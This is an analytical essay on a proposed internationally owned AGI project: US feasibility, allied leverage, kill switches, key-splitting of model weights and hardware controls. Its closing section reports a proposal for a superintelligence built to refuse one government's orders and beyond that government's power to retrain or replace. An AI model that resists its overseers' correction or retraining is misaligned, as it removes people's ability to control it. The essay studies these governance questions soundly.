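MacAskill thinks the feasibility of a joint project depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be one of the better reasons to join. If they expect an intelligence explosion, with the economy perhaps doubling in a year, they would accept much larger costs, and their allies would make more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that a joint project is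 more likely if they come to expect an explosion.

In an invented example, the ordinary view has a 75 per cent chance of prevailing, and a project would then have a 2 per cent chance of happening. Belief in an explosion has a 25 per cent chance of prevailing, and a project would then have a 20 per cent chance. The overall chance of a project is 6.5 per cent, and more than three quarters of that comes from the less likely belief. This fits MacAskill's more confident claim, that people should work out the details now in case an event suddenly changes political opinion.

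His Forethought series also makes a smaller request of the United States, which, once AI passed a set level of ability, would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A president could agree to this without giving anyone a permanent vote, though Forethought isn't sure that the technical details or the enforcement would work.

Belfield is more pessimistic about his own design. He compares a private project, an American national project and an allied project on seven qualities, and ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. Abecassis and colleagues don't need to persuade Washington, but they are unsure whether bridge powers will act before those powers become too dependent on foreign systems.

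### What other critics say

Belfield's most important disagreement with MacAskill is about voting. Belfield considers unanimity, equal votes and votes that depend partly on money, and finds that each risks deadlock or a decision against the United States. He therefore expects the US government to consult its partners and then decide for itself.

Belfield's model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway shared the costs, and the size of their contributions affected how much technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and when they got their aircraft. They could complain or leave, but the United States led the programme and gained the greatest military benefit. An AI project on this model would give allies access without formal power. With a 52 per cent share, the United States could not lose an ordinary vote,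 so Belfield's objection applies mainly to the rule that six founders must agree to major decisions. He also rules out a joint project between the United States and China, which he calls "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the military stakes and the risk of spying.

The companies might object even if the government didn't. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post by one of the people who drafted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, argues that no version of a joint project is both realistic and very useful. According to the post, pausing the race and merging all the leading laboratories would improve safety, but their chief executives have too much ego to accept it, and even Mistral, which is far behind, would resist. A new public laboratory is politically possible but would mostly be trying to catch up. The post recommends a treaty that forbids the most dangerous uses and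 developments, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Intelsat for AGI partly avoids the problem of merging companies, because it would hire one or more of them as contractors. But the companies left out would lose the right to train frontier models for AI research, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty. MacAskill lists open membership for companies and very large training runs as ways to win them over. A non-voting share in someone else's project might not satisfy a company that expects to build AGI itself.

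Brundage supports the general idea of a CERN for AI, but says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. Without one, he thinks, people will naturally be sceptical. Forethought's treaty supplies many of the missing details for countries but few for companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves for future research what rewards and threats would bring companies and other countries into a centralised American project.

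### What governments have done

The American government has become more willing to own part of the technology industry, but on behalf of Americans. Euronews (2026) reported in June that President Trump liked the idea of public stakes in AI companies and said it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually opposes Trump, had also proposed public ownership. In 2025 the administration bought 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion.

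This complicates the view in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion article. It reported that a forecasting exercise had found a new Manhattan Project infeasible because of how the administration saw the government's role in the economy. But buying a minority stake is still much easier than running a laboratory. If voters came to expect a dividend from American AI, a president would also find it harder to explain why 48 per cent of AGI profits should go to other shareholders, most of them foreign governments or companies.

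In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Both texts describe an exchange of views, and neither mentions a shared laboratory or shared profits.

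On 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who worries that domestic safety rules could make the country lose its lead is unlikely to let five other governments veto the release of a model.

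Cooperation among friendly governments has focused on supply. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for trusted collaboration on minerals, energy, computing and chip manufacturing, as well as fair competition. This kind of cooperation could give the United States a more secure supply chain without an AGI treaty.

The companies have asked for international oversight. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that at the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an institution like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for enforceable red lines. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI was backing a global governance body. An IAEA-style inspectorate would check what companies built but would not own any of it.

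Hassabis has gone further than the others. At Davos in January 2026 he said he thought he would support a pause in building larger models if every other company also paused. That condition is hard to meet, because no company can make all its rivals stop. He also said he had long hoped the last steps towards AGI would take place in an international collaboration like CERN.

As far as the public record shows, no government had proposed by mid-November 2026 that several states jointly own a frontier AI developer. The European Commission has come closest by calling for a CERN for AI, but this has so far produced only the pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute for scientists.

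### What would change the answer

On present evidence the United States would probably refuse the version of Intelsat for AGI that requires six founders to agree. It can raise the money privately, it has most of the world's AI computers, and its president has put American leadership ahead of new restrictions. It might accept the weaker treaty text, or a partnership like the F-35 programme, consulting allies but making the decisions itself.

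Any of three developments should make sceptics reconsider, because it would show that the United States was willing to exchange some control for something it needed. A leading company might fail to raise money for its next training run and need governments to invest. The Netherlands or Japan might agree to tighter export controls only in return for a guaranteed say over American models. The United States might also accept binding votes in something smaller, such as a joint testing centre. The Dutch or Japanese bargain would be the best evidence, because it would test the threat on which MacAskill's plan most depends.

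Supporters should be less confident that the United States would accept these terms if it learns to make the most advanced chips at home, or if its allies keep tightening export controls without asking for anything in return. Another shutdown like that of Fable 5, which cut off allies as well as Americans, would test the allies' leverage. If allied governments responded by holding back equipment until they were guaranteed access, that would suggest their leverage is real. If they only asked Washington for exemptions, it would be hard to believe that they could win a veto over AGI.

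## Would votes bind the state that hosts the computers?

In his proposal for Forethought, MacAskill considers the danger that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. If it sent in troops and ran the AGI for itself, the other members' votes would have little effect. A court might rule that the United States had broken the treaty, but a government with the world's only AGI would have little to fear from that ruling.

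A government that wanted to do this would need the model's weights and enough chips to run them. Intelsat for AGI proposes safeguards for both. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches, and the project would encrypt the weights so that six founders had to agree to unlock them. But of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the rule on location. It also leaves out the founders' consent to major decisions.

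### Half the data centres abroad

MacAskill would put half of the data centres in the United States, mainly to make the project attractive to the US government. Electricity is also generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply would be easier to expand than in many of them. The main proposal spreads the other half among the founders, while the treaty would let one country host all of it.

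If the United States seized the half of the project's chips on its own soil, it would lose access to the rest, but this might not hold it back for long. In the bridge-power blueprint, spending on the leading computing cluster grows 1.9-fold a year, so losing half the chips would set the country back a little over a year. The seized half would also be plenty to run the model for one government, since the full set would have been serving customers worldwide.

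The government could also use chips outside the project. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, much of it held by private companies. Anyone who had copied the weights could run them on those machines, and kill switches in the project's data centres would not stop them. The controls on chips are therefore much weaker if the controls on weights fail.

Spreading the computers across countries also makes the project harder to secure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of rules for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, requires each group of computers with access to the model weights to sit in a single facility. It forbids direct network links between these groups and requires large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. It treats training across several locations as an open question. A project that followed the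 standard might have to train each model in one country, whose government would have the first chance to seize the model.

### Who could use the kill switches

MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use the kill switches alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project with perhaps 0.2 per cent of the equity. A leader could also shut the project down by mistake. If each of the nine leaders had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one would do so in any given year would be about 9 per cent. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce this risk, but the United States could then keep the computers running by winning over a few of them.

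If a foreign leader has to send a command to turn the chips off, the United States could cut the connection first. A licence that must be regularly renewed over that connection avoids this problem, because cutting the connection would eventually stop the chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a licence of this kind. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each of which would block an essential operation unless it had a valid licence. The circuits would use random numbers to prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Several governments could hold the keys, and a licence would then be valid only if enough of them had signed it. Anyone trying to run the chips without permission would have to defeat many circuits on every chip.

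Engineers have not yet built a working version of this for governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that enforcement built into chips is still largely theoretical, and that schemes that require several countries to agree before chips can be disabled lack a detailed design. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) adds that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic a response to some threats, because it also stops unrelated work.

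New chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had an off-switch, up to an eighth of the chips would still lack one after three years. If AGI arrived before chips with off-switches were common, the United States could run it on older chips.

A quicker option is to change the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they have certain common security features. People with physical access to the chips could attack this system, though they might need expensive equipment and find it hard to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. The system is therefore a fair defence against smugglers, but a much weaker one against the American government, which could order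 the chips' American designers to help.

Cutting the electricity is simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an operator could unplug a data centre and other countries could check this from its power use, or perhaps with thermal images. Such checks would let a cooperative host prove that it had stopped, but would not let anyone else stop a host that refused.

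### Chips that each founder could destroy

MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He gives an alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own chips if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The United States might find this easier to accept because no other country could disable American chips. The Netherlands could destroy chips on Dutch soil without advanced technology. But to destroy any chips it owned in Virginia, it would again depend on a remote switch that the United States might block.

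The strength of this threat would depend on how the chips were divided among the founders. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the United States would own about 78 per cent of the chips and the other eight founders could destroy only 22 per cent. If each founder owned a ninth, those eight could destroy 89 per cent, but the United States would be unlikely to pay for most of a project on those terms.

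*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a LessWrong post, suggests a harsher version, in which allies would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best AI, and could destroy American data centres if it withdrew that access. The post also mentions putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Allies might well carry out this threat if the United States tried to dominate them. They would be much less likely to do so over one lost vote, because they would also be destroying a service their own economies relied on.

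### How six of nine founders could share a key

MacAskill suggests using a method called Shamir's secret sharing for the weights. The project could encrypt them with a secret number, the key, and give each founder a share of that key.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 7 and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each founder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two founders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One founder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

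To require six founders, the project would use a curve instead of a line:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each of the nine founders gets one point. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, including *k*. With five points, every possible key fits equally well, so five founders who pooled their shares would know no more than an outsider. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with remainders that makes this exactly true.)

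Of the 84 possible groups of six among the nine founders, 28 exclude the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock the model without American consent and run it in the data centres outside the United States, even though the voting rules require America's 52 per cent for any major decision. Washington would probably object. The project could solve this by requiring two keys to unlock the model and giving one to the United States. The other eight founders would share the second key, which any five of them could recover. Six founders would still have to agree, but the United States would always be one of them.

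### Copying a model while it runs

When six founders combine their shares of the key, a computer recovers it, decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips. Whoever controls those machines may then be able to copy the weights, and the founders cannot undo the copying by withdrawing their consent. The weights have to stay decrypted for as long as the model is serving customers, and also throughout training, because the chips use and change them at every step.

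Splitting the key would therefore mainly protect a finished model in storage. This could help if the founders decided to delay deploying it. But it would do much less in MacAskill's example, because a government that seized the data centres while AGI was running might find the weights already unlocked.

Ideally, the model would run without its weights ever being revealed. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) describes two cryptographic ways to do this. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a piece of every number and calculate with their own pieces. The paper ruled out both methods for training large models because they needed far too much extra computing.

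It proposed giving each party a different part of the model instead. This requires little extra computing, but the protection is weaker because a party might train replacements for the parts it lacks. A country with most of the world's AI chips would be best able to do so. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed all three methods of sharing control over a model as unsolved problems.

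Splitting a model between computers on two continents would also make it slow. Language models write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece would need at least one round trip across the Atlantic, which takes roughly 0.08 seconds. An answer of 1,000 pieces would take at least 80 seconds, not counting computation.

Special hardware might protect the weights with less delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use it. The weights could leave only in encrypted form, and perhaps only certain other devices could decrypt them. If the United States seized a data centre, it would then be unable to copy the model to other machines. The enclosure would have to withstand a government that held the chips and had plenty of time to work on them, and several technical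 problems remain, according to the paper.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that secure hardware will make theft substantially harder and says it could support international agreements, but also cautions that it is "not a complete solution on its own". No public research has demonstrated hardware that can protect a running frontier model from the government that controls the building.

### Whether more members make theft easier

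MacAskill lists weaker security as a possible disadvantage of an international project compared with a purely American one, because more people and governments would be involved. The risk depends on what each member holds. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing its material to spies. If every founder has a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 61 per cent. If each has only a share of the key, a thief needs six shares, and the chance falls to about one in 16,000.

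Sharing the key among more members can make a stored model harder to steal. It does not protect a running model, which a spy could copy from any data centre with poor security. It also does not protect the ideas behind the model, which an engineer can remember and take home.

One reply to the objection is to vary access by member. The founders, who are few and mostly have experience of sharing secrets, could have full access, while later members and countries in good standing used the models through an API. But if full access means a working copy of the weights, each founder could run the model without asking the others, and the rule that six must agree would have no effect. For the rule to work, even the founders would have to accept encrypted shares of the weights and use the model on computers that the project controlled.

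### Where the other proposals would put the computers

| Proposal | Location of the computers | Who would hold the weights | How members could stop the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | One central site and one to five computing hubs | Anyone at first; as models become riskier, the institution and licensed companies, then the institution alone | Not stated |
| Bridge-power partnership | A few core facilities, as far as possible in member states | For the founders to decide | Not stated |
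| MAGIC | One site in a neutral country, or fewer than ten laboratories | MAGIC | Not stated |
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The project, with founders' consent needed to unlock them | Kill switches, or destroying their own chips |

MAGIC relies on the choice of host. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stable politics and strong relations with both the United States and China. With a neutral host, neither rival would control the computers at first. But a country of about six million people could not defend them against a great power, and an attacker would have only one site to capture.

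The Centre for Future Generations proposes a CERN for AI whose central site, where in-house teams would do the sensitive research, would be separate from its computing hubs. It also suggests a research programme on tamper-resistant hardware to verify how people use AI chips, so CERN for AI might help to develop the controls that a joint project needs. An EU host that seized the site would risk its place in the single market, which may be a better deterrent than an untested kill switch.

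Abecassis and colleagues worry most about computers that are foreign-owned or located outside the partnership's member countries. A foreign provider could plant security flaws, alter the model's behaviour or cut off the service. They think better hardware security might eventually make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. But a member that hosted a core facility would have the same physical access. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core facilities than member states, so most members would have to trust another member with the machines.

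### A model that refuses to help

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* also proposes designing superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. Intelsat for AGI goes part of the way. It makes the limits on the AI's constitution a major decision, and those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to one country. If this worked, a government that seized the data centres would have a model that refused to help it break the agreement.

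Whoever has the weights can change them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards, and a host government could do the same. The LessWrong post accepts that a commitment would be binding only if the United States were unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which the post says might seem insane to Americans. Checking the commitment would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting technology.

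The post therefore suggests a two-year commitment. Two years might cover a period of very rapid software progress, after which the United States would again need its allies' chips. But the allies would still have to stop the United States from retraining the model during that time, which would require the same unproven controls on chips and weights.
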